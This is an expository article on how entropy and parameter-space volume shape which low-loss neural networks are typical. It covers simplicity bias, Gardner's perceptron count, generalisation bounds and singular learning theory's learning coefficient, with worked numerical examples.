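# Entropy and the typical solutions of neural network loss landscapes

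## What it means to count low-loss networks

A neural network's loss landscape is its error plotted against all of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A modern network has millions or billions of parameters, and enormous regions of the landscape are equally low, so many different settings fit the same data equally well. Some of these networks do well on new data and others do badly, and even two that behave identically can work differently inside. Some researchers, building on statistical physics, study what most of these networks have in common and whether trained networks resemble that majority. They measure "most" by the share of parameter space the networks fill, and entropy is the logarithm of such a share.

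### From parameters to functions

A network's parameters are its weights, which multiply the signals passing between neurons, and its biases, which shift them. The list of all N parameters is written θ. Each choice of θ makes the network compute some function, such as one from images to labels. The loss L(θ) measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training data, the n examples used to adjust the parameters. Training usually means gradient descent, which takes many small downhill steps on the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope at each step from a random batch of training examples. A network generalises if it also does well on test data, which are examples held back from training.

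Many parameter settings give the same function. Take a network with one hidden layer of h neurons:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_hσ(w_h·x + b_h)

Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the input x, applies a simple nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight a. Swapping two neurons together with all their weights only reorders the sum of their outputs, so a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Often σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weight gives the same function. Any positive factor works, so each setting of the weights lies on a continuous curve of equivalent settings. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, the neuron is called dead, and its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function. Zhao,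 Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue many more symmetries, including one in the attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind language models.

These redundancies are larger for some functions than for others. If a function needs only three of the ten neurons, the other seven can contribute almost nothing to the output, and the freedom in their weights adds to the function's volume. Finite data add a looser kind of redundancy, because two networks can agree on every training example and disagree on all other inputs. Only this looser kind allows one low-loss network to generalise better than another.

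Networks can compute the same function through different mechanisms. The clearest example is a two-layer linear network, where σ is the identity and the layers multiply the input by two matrices in turn. Multiplying the first matrix by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse leaves the output unchanged, but the activity of the hidden layer can look completely different. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived the complete set of optimal weights for such networks. From this set they picked a solution that performs the task as well as any other optimum, but whose hidden-layer activity, plotted item by item, forms the shape of an elephant.

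### Volume, entropy and the choice of measure

Continuous parameters have infinitely many settings, so counting them means measuring volume. That requires a reference measure, a distribution over parameters that fixes how much each region counts before any data arrive. Ordinary geometric volume works poorly for this because low-loss regions can extend to infinity, as the ReLU curves above do. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found the same problem in practice. Some pixels in a set of handwritten digits are never used, so the weights attached to them can grow indefinitely without affecting the loss. The usual solution is to take the distribution from which a network's initial weights are drawn, normally Gaussian or uniform, as the reference measure. The volume of a set of networks is then the probability that a freshly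 initialised network lands in it. Bayesian statisticians would call this reference measure the prior.

The entropy of a structure is the logarithm of the volume of parameter settings that have it. A property is typical of a low-loss set if almost all of the set's volume has that property. Two related quantities are the learning coefficient, which is the exponent with which low-loss volume shrinks as the loss tolerance goes to zero, and local entropy, which is the log-volume of low-loss settings near a given solution. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance that a random draw from the initialisation distribution of Pythia 31M, a small language model, would behave almost identically to the model itself. They put it at one in a number with about 360 million zeros, or roughly twelve factors of ten for each parameter. The model is therefore extremely rare among random networks, but the estimate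 doesn't show whether it is rare among networks that predict text equally well, which is the relevant comparison here.

Suppose a network has 100 weights, each either +1 or −1. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, point out that a computer visiting a new one every nanosecond would need more than ten trillion years to see them all. Suppose also that two internal structures fit the training data equally well. Structure A requires particular values for 20 particular weights and leaves the other 80 free, so 2⁸⁰ settings have it. Structure B fixes 30 weights but comes in 50 variants, perhaps because different neurons can do the same job. It therefore has 50 × 2⁷⁰ settings, ignoring the few that satisfy two variants at once. The ratio is 1,024 to 50, or about 20 to 1 in favour of A, because the 50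 variants make up for fewer than six of the ten extra weights that B fixes. The corresponding entropies are 80 ln 2 ≈ 55.5 for A and 70 ln 2 + ln 50 ≈ 52.4 for B.

The calculation so far counted every setting equally. Suppose instead that the reference measure makes each weight −1 with probability 0.6 and +1 with probability 0.4, and that A needs its 20 weights at +1 while B needs its 30 at −1. The volume of A is then 0.4²⁰, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, and the volume of B is 50 × 0.6³⁰, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or roughly 1,000 times larger. Even with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, B's volume is about 7 times A's. The structures, data and loss have not changed, so anyone who calls a structure typical needs to specify the measure and justify choosing it over others.

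When one region has 20 times the volume of another, a random sample still sometimes lands in the smaller one. In networks of ordinary size this almost never happens, because entropy adds up over parameters. If one region's entropy is higher by an average of δ per parameter, its volume is e^(Nδ) times as large, where N is the number of parameters. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) gives the geometric version, in which a minimum twice as flat along every parameter fills 2^N times the volume. Even a region only 0.1% wider along each of a million parameters has about 10⁴³⁴ times the volume. For the same reason, an error of only 0.001 per parameter in an entropy estimate can make the smaller region appear larger by a similar factor.

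### When the losses differ

So far A and B had the same loss. The posterior deals with the case where they don't, by reweighting the reference measure μ in favour of low loss:

posterior(θ) ∝ μ(θ) · exp(−n L(θ) / T)

Here L is the average loss per training example and T is the temperature. At very high temperature, the loss hardly matters and the posterior is essentially the reference measure. As T falls towards zero, the posterior concentrates on the settings with the lowest loss. At T = 1, if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, the formula is Bayes' rule. When some settings make no training errors, a simple method called Guess and Check can sample from them by drawing parameters from the reference measure until a draw fits the training data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) note in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that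 the computation this requires grows so fast with the size of the training set that the method is practical only for tiny problems.

The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its posterior weight before normalising. If the loss is roughly constant across the region, this comes to

F ≈ n L / T − S

where S is the region's entropy. The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Go back to the 100 weights with every setting counting equally, where A leads by about 3 units of entropy, and suppose that the total loss nL of B is 5 units lower. At T = 1 the loss outweighs the entropy and B is more probable, by about 7 to 1. At T = 2 the loss advantage is worth only 2.5 units and A is back in front, by a little under 2 to 1.

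Multiplying the formula by T gives the free energy, which is energy minus temperature times entropy. As the number of parameters grows, probability concentrates entirely on the states with the lowest free energy per parameter, a standard result explained in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (Zhang, Saxe and colleagues, 2018) applies this trade-off with the ratio of parameters to training examples acting as the temperature. When data are scarce, a wide, shallow minimum can therefore have lower free energy than a narrow one with lower loss. Each new example increases the total penalty for a given average loss, while the contribution from the minimum's width stays the same.

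### Gardner's count

The physicist Elizabeth Gardner introduced this approach to neural networks in the late 1980s, most fully in a 1988 paper. She studied the perceptron, a single-layer network that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its N inputs. Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether a given learning rule could store a set of patterns. Gardner asked what fraction of all possible weight settings store them, regardless of the learning rule. For random patterns with random labels, this volume behaves like e^(Nφ), where φ, the entropy per weight, falls as the number of patterns grows. Malatesta (2025), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, goes through the calculation, which shows that solutions run out at 2N patterns for continuous weights and at about 0.83N for weights of ±1. Thomas Cover had found the 2N limit by other means in 1965. The new results were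 the volume itself and the discovery that its logarithm, per weight, hardly varies between large random datasets. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, written as a tribute after Gardner's death, stressed that the approach gives not only the capacity but also the number of networks that make any chosen number of errors and how similar the solutions are to one another.

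### Tasks on which to test the idea

Much of the evidence comes from toy problems such as modular addition, in which a network receives two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and must return the remainder when their sum is divided by p. With p = 12, for example, 10 + 3 gives 1, just as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Experimenters train the network on some of the p² possible sums and test it on the rest.

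The term grokking was coined for networks trained on tables like this one, which can generalise suddenly, long after fitting their training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half took nearly a million steps to reach that level. Because the early and late networks have nearly the same training accuracy, grokking is a natural place to look for other differences between them, including volume. Power and colleagues also found that weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights towards zero, more than halved the data needed compared with most of the other changes they tried. In Bayesian terms, weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred at zero, so this is some evidence that the choice of reference measure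 matters outside invented examples.

In the teacher-student setting, a teacher network with fixed weights labels the data, and a student network learns from those labels. The experimenter knows the correct solution neuron by neuron, so the overlap between the student's neurons and the teacher's can serve as an order parameter, a measurable number that distinguishes one internal structure from another.

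### Four claims that people run together

Discussions of typical networks tend to slide between four statements:

- Most low-loss volume belongs to networks that compute simple functions.
- Most of it belongs to networks that generalise.
- Most of it belongs to networks that share a mechanism.
- The networks that training finds resemble the majority.

Simplicity leads to generalisation only if the true function is simple. Two problems can share a training set and differ everywhere else, so the simple functions that fit the set may be right about one and wrong about the other. Pakman and colleagues make a similar point about the volume hypothesis, their name for the claim about generalisation. They regard it as a consequence of the bias towards simple functions, and observe that generalising well depends on the test data as well as the training set.

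The claim about training is also separate, which is easy to miss because Scherlis and Belrose use "volume hypothesis" for a statement about what gradient descent does. In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that training draws samples from the posterior, which they think is probably false for real networks. They favour a weaker form, in which training selects low-loss regions in proportion to their volume but may not sample fairly within each region. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that typical and trained networks differ in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a deep network. When the network is wide compared with its depth, the solutions that generalise well do not dominate the volume, but gradient descent still generalises.

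Networks that compute the same function also need not share a mechanism, and it is hard to agree on what counts as the same mechanism. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported two algorithms in networks trained on modular addition. Both place the numbers around a circle. The Clock adds the angles of the two inputs, while the Pizza takes the midpoint of their two points and works out which slice of the disc it falls in. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied whole groups of neurons in the same kinds of network and found nearly identical disc-shaped representations in both. They concluded that both kinds use the same algorithm.

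The level of description matters when counting networks because it determines which volumes are added together. Suppose structure B has 2,000 variants instead of 50, and every setting counts equally. If we treat each variant as a separate mechanism, A outnumbers each of them by 1,024 to 1. If we treat them all as one mechanism, B outnumbers A by about 2 to 1.

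## The view that simple functions fill most of the low-loss volume

Many researchers expect the typical low-loss network to compute a simple function, because far more parameter settings produce each simple function than each complicated one. If the true rule is also simple, the typical network should generalise. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) contains the best-known version of this idea. The parameter-function map sends each parameter setting to the function the network computes with it. The volume of a function f is the probability P(f) that a setting drawn at random from the reference measure produces f.

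### A ceiling on complex functions

The standard measure of a function's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. No algorithm can compute K(f) in general, so experimenters use an estimate K̃(f), usually based on how far a compression program can shrink a list of the function's outputs. The bound is

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

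where a and b are constants that depend on the map and the complexity measure but not on f. With a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the largest volume that a function can have.

*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2019) outlines the reasoning. Suppose the weights have finite precision, as they do on any computer. A program with unlimited time could run the network at every setting of the weights, list the functions and work out the probability of each. It could then give the more probable functions shorter code words. A standard coding method gives a function of probability P a word of about log₂(1/P) bits, so a function that turns up once in 1,024 draws gets about ten bits. That word, together with the program that builds the code, is a complete description of the function. K(f) therefore can't exceed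 log₂(1/P(f)) by more than roughly the length of the program, and rearranging gives the upper bound on P(f). The bound is useful only if the program is short compared with K(f). Valle Pérez and colleagues expect that it is for neural networks, since reading in a list of weights and evaluating the network on every input takes few instructions.

The bound rules out complex functions with large volumes, but it doesn't show that simple functions have large volumes, or even that the map favours some functions over others. For example, a function of seven yes-or-no inputs can be written as a list of 128 output bits, one for each combination of inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions. A map with no bias would give each one a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, and it would still satisfy the bound, because no function needs much more than 128 bits to write down. Valle Pérez and colleagues accept that the theory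 only describes the form a bias would take, and that experiments are needed to show that one exists.

Dingle and colleagues derive a partial substitute for the missing lower bound. Functions that lie at least Δ bits below their ceiling have a combined probability of at most 2^(1−Δ), up to a constant factor. A random draw therefore usually lands on a function near its ceiling, but any particular simple function may still be far below its own. The team found such cases in the map from RNA sequences to folded shapes. Two shapes had the same estimated complexity, but one was about 560 times as probable, because the other contains isolated bonds that rarely form.

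Random neural networks also give some simple functions very low probability. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2019), studied very wide random ReLU networks that classify strings of d bits. They proved that changing the network's answer takes, on average, at least √(d/(2π ln d)) flipped bits, even if one picks the best bits to flip. For 1,000 bits, that is about five. When they flipped bits at random in simulations, it took about a third of the string on average. For a function picked uniformly from all possible functions, it takes about one flip with the best choice of bits and two with random flips. Random networks are therefore strongly biased towards functions that ignore small changes in the input. The parity function, which indicates whether the number of ones is odd, has a very short program, but every single flip changes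 its answer, and its probability is exponentially small in d.

### Counting Boolean functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the idea on the 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of seven inputs. They used a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and drew up to ten billion parameter settings. Some functions came up repeatedly, which would almost never happen in so few draws if all functions were equally likely. The probability of the r-th most common function closely followed 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), a formula with no adjustable constants. The formula implies that the most common function fills about 1.1% of parameter space. Extrapolating it to the rarest function gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, although ten billion draws can directly show only about ten orders.

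All the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct chunks that a compression algorithm needs to rebuild the list of outputs. Other complexity metrics, including the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, showed the same trend. Switching between Gaussian and uniform parameter distributions, or changing their variance, made little difference. This is reassuring because the choice of measure easily reversed the ranking of the invented structures A and B.

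Direct counting is impossible for larger networks, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that random networks match exactly in the limit of infinite width. They used it to estimate the total volume of networks that fit the labels of 10,000 training images. The estimate fell by many orders of magnitude as they replaced more of the true labels with random ones.

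### The chaotic regime

These experiments left open whether simplicity bias was responsible for good generalisation, because nobody had a way to weaken the bias. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did so by replacing the ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function, and varying σ_w, which sets the spread of the random weights. When σ_w exceeds a threshold, deep tanh networks become chaotic, so small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs produce unrelated signals. The bias weakened as σ_w rose further above this threshold.

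They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. On simple target functions, networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than networks with σ_w = 8. On very complex targets, both did badly. The bias toward simple functions was too weak at σ_w = 8, even though the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function.

This is because the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK), all the functions of complexity K together have a volume proportional to 2^((1−α)K). When α = 1, every level of complexity has the same total volume. When α = 0.8, the functions at K = 128 together have about a million times the volume of those at K = 28. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution over complexity at σ_w = 1 and a strong bias towards complex functions at σ_w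 = 8.

A flat distribution means that simple functions do not fill most of the reference measure, even in a network with a strong bias toward them. They dominate only after the data rule out most other functions. Suppose the target has a complexity of 30 bits and there are 64 training examples with yes-or-no labels. A complex function unrelated to the target fits all the labels with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so only about that fraction of the volume at each high level of complexity remains. The target retains all of its volume, which is about 2⁻³⁰ of a level. Its volume is therefore about 2³⁴, or 17 billion, times what remains at any one of these levels. If all functions had started with equal volume, the target would be one of 2⁶⁴ equally likely functions that fit.

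Mingard and colleagues made a similar calculation from measured quantities. They multiplied the volume at each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions there would fit the training set. The result closely matched the complexities of the functions that a variant of SGD found, at both values of σ_w and for several targets and training-set sizes. The calculation does not model the training process, so this match helps to rule out the possibility that large weights worsened generalisation only by disrupting training. The evidence is weaker for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, because those systems were too large for the full calculation. Raising σ_w still shifted random networks towards complex functions and worsened generalisation on both datasets.

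Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) proved the extreme case in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, an earlier version of the same work. In infinitely wide tanh networks, as depth and σ_w both go to infinity, the outputs for different inputs become independent fair coin flips, so every function has the same volume and the bias toward simple functions disappears.

### How many examples a random draw needs

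If the target function fills a large volume of parameter space, a generalisation guarantee follows. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves this for Guess and Check, which draws random networks until one fits the training set. The proof assumes that a teacher network generated the labels. Let p be the probability that one random draw computes the same function as the teacher. The argument has four steps.

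1. On average it takes 1/p draws to get a match with the teacher. The chance that t draws contain no match is (1 − p)^t, which is at most e^(−pt). With t = ln(1/δ)/p draws, that chance is at most δ.
2. A match fits every training set, so Guess and Check stops there if it hasn't stopped already. Its result is therefore almost certainly one of the first t networks, and those networks do not depend on the training data.
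3. A network that errs on more than a fraction ε of all inputs fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn).
4. The chance that any such bad network among the t fits the training set is at most t·e^(−εn). To push this below δ, n must be at least (ln t + ln(1/δ))/ε. Since t is about 1/p, the main term is ln(1/p)/ε.

With the constants worked out, Buzaglo and colleagues show that the network has an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

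n > [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

Suppose that p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Waiting for a match would take about 10³⁰ draws, far too many for a practical training method. But by the formula, 804 examples are enough for an error below 10% with 95% confidence. The number of examples is so much smaller because it grows only as the logarithm of 1/p, while the number of draws grows as 1/p.

The same reasoning shows that the share of the low-loss volume occupied by networks with errors above ε shrinks exponentially with n. In this example, with 2,000 training examples, that share is below one in a billion for all but about one in a billion training sets. This proves the volume hypothesis, assuming p is not too small. How well random low-loss networks generalise in experiments is a separate question, and researchers disagree about it.

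### Narrow teachers

Using the guarantee requires a lower bound on p. Buzaglo and colleagues obtain one by assuming that the teacher has few neurons in each layer. The student has the same depth but wider layers. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, and the reference measure treats all values as equally likely. The activation function must give zero for an input of zero.

A wide student can reproduce the teacher by copying its neurons and switching off all the others. Switching a neuron off is cheapest if it has a scaling factor that multiplies its incoming signal, as in many practical networks. Its scaling factor and bias must then be zero, but its incoming and outgoing weights can take any values. If layer l has d_l neurons in the student and d*_l in the teacher, counting the parameters that need particular values gives

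ln(1/p) ≤ Σ_l (d*_l · d*_(l−1) + 2d_l) · ln Q

The first term grows with the teacher's weights, and the second adds only two parameters for each student neuron.

For example, a student with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, one output and weights with four possible values has about 1.03 million parameters. If a teacher with hidden layers of 10 neurons made the labels, the sum is 310 + 4,002 = 4,312 parameters, which gives about 60,000 examples for an error below 10% with 95% confidence. The classical bound, which counts every possible setting of the student, requires 14 million. Without scaling factors, a student that copies the teacher must also set the weights from unused neurons into the copied ones to zero, which raises the requirement to about 156,000. With scaling factors, doubling the width of the student's hidden layers roughly quadruples its parameters but raises the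 requirement only from about 60,000 examples to about 115,000.

Nobody knows whether real tasks have narrow teachers. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how narrow a teacher would have to be for the bound to explain the accuracy of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. The teacher would have to do the task with about 241,000 parameters and an eighth of ResNet18's channels, the convolutional counterpart of neurons. They could not check whether such a network exists, because small networks are hard to train even when good parameter settings exist.

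The theorem also relies on weights that can be exactly zero, and weights drawn from a Gaussian never are. The paper has a version for continuous weights in networks with one hidden layer, but it requires the training inputs to stay a minimum angle away from the teacher's boundaries. The paper reports that on ordinary Gaussian data these margins were so small that this version did no better than the discrete one.

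### Is the claim a tautology?

It is circular to explain why a random low-loss network generalises by saying that generalising networks fill most of the low-loss volume, because the chance of drawing one is their share of that volume. Pakman and colleagues call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation and rely instead on simplicity bias, which belongs to the architecture and the reference measure and exists before anyone chooses a task. Lempel-Ziv complexity, similarly, depends only on a function's outputs. Simplicity bias and Lempel-Ziv complexity could have been unrelated, so the claim that they go together is not a tautology.

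Simplicity bias helps only if the true rule is simple, as *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out. Averaged over all 2¹²⁸ possible targets, every learner gets half of the unseen inputs right, so a bias that helps on simple targets must hurt on others. Mingard and colleagues found, for example, that trained networks can do worse than chance on parity. They also cite evidence that common image data are fairly simple. MNIST images have 784 pixel values but vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values but vary in only about 35.

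*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) questions whether the bias should be called a bias toward simplicity. A function can have a short description in one language and a long one in another, so the choice of language is already part of the bias. If we called a function simple because networks give it a large volume, the claim that simple functions fill most of the volume would be a tautology. Several independent complexity measures agree, which partly answers this objection. But parity has a tiny volume even though a short program can compute it, so for wide ReLU networks "insensitive to small changes in the input" is more accurate than "simple".

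Even when the true rule is fairly simple, learning may favor a still simpler wrong rule when there are few examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as choosing the shortest total description, which is the length of the rule plus the bits needed to correct its errors. Suppose a shortcut takes 20 bits and mislabels 5% of examples, while the true rule takes 60 bits and makes no mistakes. Correcting the shortcut takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the true rule gives a shorter total description only after about 140 examples. This is the trade-off between energy and entropy again, with the rule's description length in place of entropy.

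### From functions to mechanisms

If a function leaves many parameters free, you can describe it by listing only the others, so a large volume implies a short description. Buzaglo and colleagues show how a short description can also imply a large volume. Suppose every program is a string of 1,000 bits, but the computer ignores everything after the first end marker. A program that finishes after 50 bits leaves 950 free, so at least one string in 2⁵⁰ runs it. If each program counted only once, without the padding, short programs would have no advantage. The bias therefore depends on how parameters encode functions. In a simple family of linear networks, tested on data whose true rule used a single input, random draws that fitted the data favoured sparse rules only when the networks were deep. Two or three layers gave little improvement over one.

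The argument applies to functions but not to the mechanisms that compute them. A function's volume is the sum of the volumes of all its mechanisms, and the complexity bound limits only that sum. Suppose that structures A and B from the 100-weight example compute the same function. They then have the same Kolmogorov complexity, but A has about 20 times the volume of B when every setting counts equally. Likewise, we can't tell from the complexity of modular addition how its volume is divided between the Clock and Pizza mechanisms.

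The narrow-teacher proof has the same gap. It counts students that contain an exact copy of the teacher, which is enough for a lower bound on p. But Buzaglo and colleagues define a match by outputs alone, so p also includes students that compute the same function in other ways, and these may be far more numerous. For example, a student could replace one teacher neuron with several copies whose outgoing weights add up to the original's. With enough data, a typical student that fits the training set will behave much like the teacher, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to contain the teacher's neurons.

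## The view that the most degenerate solutions dominate

Two mechanisms that compute the same function have the same loss on every dataset, so only the volume around each can make one more typical than the other. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe has developed since the early 2000s, compares these volumes. In this theory, a solution is degenerate if its parameters can change in many ways without changing its outputs. As the tolerance for error shrinks, the low-loss volume concentrates around the most degenerate of the best solutions.

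Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, and the researcher Jesse Hoogland have argued that this matters for deep learning. Hoogland put the case boldly in the essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, arguing that degenerate solutions use fewer effective parameters and so compute simpler functions, which generalise better.

### How fast the volume shrinks

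Two models each have two weights between −1 and 1, and the correct output is always zero. The first model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one, its average squared error is w₁² + w₂², which is zero only when both weights are zero. The second model passes a single such input through one linear hidden neuron, so it outputs w₁w₂x and its average squared error is w₁²w₂². This error is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the solutions form a cross along the two weight axes.

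For the first model, the region where the error is at most ε is a disc of area πε. For the cross, the area is 2√ε log(1/ε) + 4√ε, with natural logarithms here and below. At ε = 0.0001, the areas are about 0.0003 and 0.22, a ratio of about 700. At ε = 0.000001, the ratio is about 10,000.

Watanabe proved that, under conditions discussed below, low-loss volume always follows a law of this kind as ε goes to zero:

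V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here ε is the tolerated excess over the lowest possible loss, and the loss is an average over all the data the task could produce, not just the training set. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, the whole number m is the multiplicity, and c is a constant. The disc has λ = 1 and m = 1. The cross has λ = 1/2 and m = 2, and its volume includes a logarithm because m is greater than 1. A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly as ε decreases.

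*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies the same law to a small ball around one solution, where the exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient, or LLC. When m = 1, the paper interprets λ as the approximate number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss settings each time a small loss tolerance is halved. It estimates the LLC in trained networks by sampling nearby parameters.

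The centre of the cross is a singularity, a point where the set of solutions stops being a smooth curve or surface. From there you can change either weight without raising the loss, but not both at once. In this example the crossing adds only the logarithm, but a sharper singularity can lower λ itself. The loss (w₂² − w₁³)² is zero along a curve with a sharp point at the origin. The LLC is 5/12 at the origin and 1/2 everywhere else on the curve, so almost all the low-loss area collects around the origin as ε goes to zero. The share elsewhere falls only as ε^(1/12), so ε has to be a trillion times smaller to cut that share tenfold.

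The most degenerate solutions dominate in the sense that the learning coefficient of a whole model is, in general, the smallest local learning coefficient (LLC) among its best solutions.

### Calculating the coefficient

A single term w² has λ = 1/2, and a flatter term w⁴ has λ = 1/4. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, lists rules for combining terms that involve separate weights. If the terms are added, their values of λ add. If they are multiplied, the product has the smallest λ among them, and m increases when terms tie for the smallest. These rules give λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for the disc and λ = 1/2 with m = 2 for the cross.

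A classical statistical model with d parameters has a single best setting, and the loss curves upward from it in every direction. The loss is a sum of d squares, so λ = d/2. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet described a loss with ten weights, only eight of which appear as squares. The other two weights don't affect the loss, so λ is 4 instead of 5.

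Most losses are not simple sums and products of separate terms, so Watanabe's method relies on resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It guarantees a change of coordinates after which the excess loss is, locally, a product of even powers u₁^(2k₁)u₂^(2k₂)… times a factor that is never zero. The change of coordinates stretches volume by a factor proportional to u₁^(h₁)u₂^(h₂)…, and λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k) over all the coordinates. For the disc, setting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and stretches area by |u|, so k = 1, h = 1 and λ = 2/2 = 1, as before.

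### Spare neurons and split neurons

Hoogland divides redundancy into generic and non-generic symmetries. Generic symmetries, such as swapping neurons or rescaling a ReLU neuron, come from the architecture, so they do little to distinguish one solution from another. Non-generic symmetries exist only at some solutions, such as those with dead neurons.

Suppose a network has 20 inputs, ten tanh neurons, one output and no biases, which makes 210 weights. If the true function needs all ten neurons, the learning coefficient λ is 105. If it needs only three, one solution is to set the outgoing weights of the other seven to zero. This fixes those seven weights and the 63 weights of the working neurons, but leaves the 140 incoming weights of the unused neurons free. λ is therefore at most 70/2 = 35. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives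 a formula for such networks that gives the same bound. So far, this is another way for simplicity bias to arise.

Unlike the complexity bound, λ can also distinguish between two mechanisms that compute the same function. Suppose a teacher with a single tanh neuron and 20 inputs generated the labels, and the student has two such neurons. The student can match the teacher by using one neuron and switching the other off, or by making both neurons copies of the teacher's and splitting its outgoing weight between them.

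- **One neuron off.** The working neuron's 21 weights and the idle neuron's outgoing weight are fixed, and 20 weights are free. The LLC is 22/2 = 11.
- **Two copies.** The loss rises as a square in 21 directions. In 20 others the copies' incoming weights drift apart in a way that cancels at first, so the loss rises only as a fourth power. One direction is free. The LLC is 21/2 + 20/4 = 15.5.

Solutions with one neuron switched off therefore dominate, and by a wide margin once there are many examples. With only one input the order reverses, because the LLC is 1.5 with one neuron off and 1.25 with two copies. The value of 1.25 also follows from Kurumadani's formula. Which mechanism is typical thus depends on details of the architecture, even when the function is the same.

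### Trading loss against degeneracy

The volume law leads to a formula for the free energy. With n training examples and a temperature of 1, the posterior multiplies the weight of each setting by e^(−nL). A setting whose excess loss is far above 1/n counts for almost nothing, and one whose excess is far below 1/n counts almost in full. The posterior weight of a region is therefore roughly e^(−nL) at its best setting, times the volume V(1/n). Putting ε = 1/n into the volume law and taking minus the logarithm gives

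F ≈ n L + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant

- **n L** is the total training loss of the region's best setting. It grows in proportion to the amount of data.
- **λ log n** is the cost of precision. More data narrow the range of settings that fit well enough, so the region loses entropy. Each tenfold increase in data costs about 2.3λ.
- **(m − 1) log log n** is a small discount for solutions where several flat pieces cross. With m = 2 and a million examples it is worth only about 2.6.
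- **The constant** contains c and the density of the reference measure near the solution. It does not grow with n.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects the second term to description length. The leading term in the length of the code for a model's parameters is λ log n, so a lower λ makes the model more compressible.

If two regions have the same loss on every dataset, the loss terms cancel, and the region with lower λ is more probable by a factor of about n to the power of the difference in λ. For the two-neuron student with 20 inputs, the difference is 4.5, so with 10,000 examples, switching one neuron off is about 10¹⁸ times as probable as splitting the work between both, if the constants are similar. This ratio grows with n, whereas the ratio favoring structure A in the case of 100 binary weights was fixed at 20 to 1.

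When the losses differ, which solution dominates depends on the amount of data, n. Suppose solution A has an excess loss of 0.01 and λ = 10, while solution B has no excess loss and λ = 30. A has an extra penalty of 0.01n for its errors, and B has an extra penalty of 20 log n for its complexity.

| Examples | A's extra loss | B's extra complexity cost | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 138 | A, by more than 10⁵⁵ to 1 |
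| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | A, by more than 10³⁶ to 1 |
| 19,000 | 190 | 197 | A, by about 1,100 to 1 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 198 | B, by about 7 to 1 |
| 21,000 | 210 | 199 | B, by about 57,000 to 1 |

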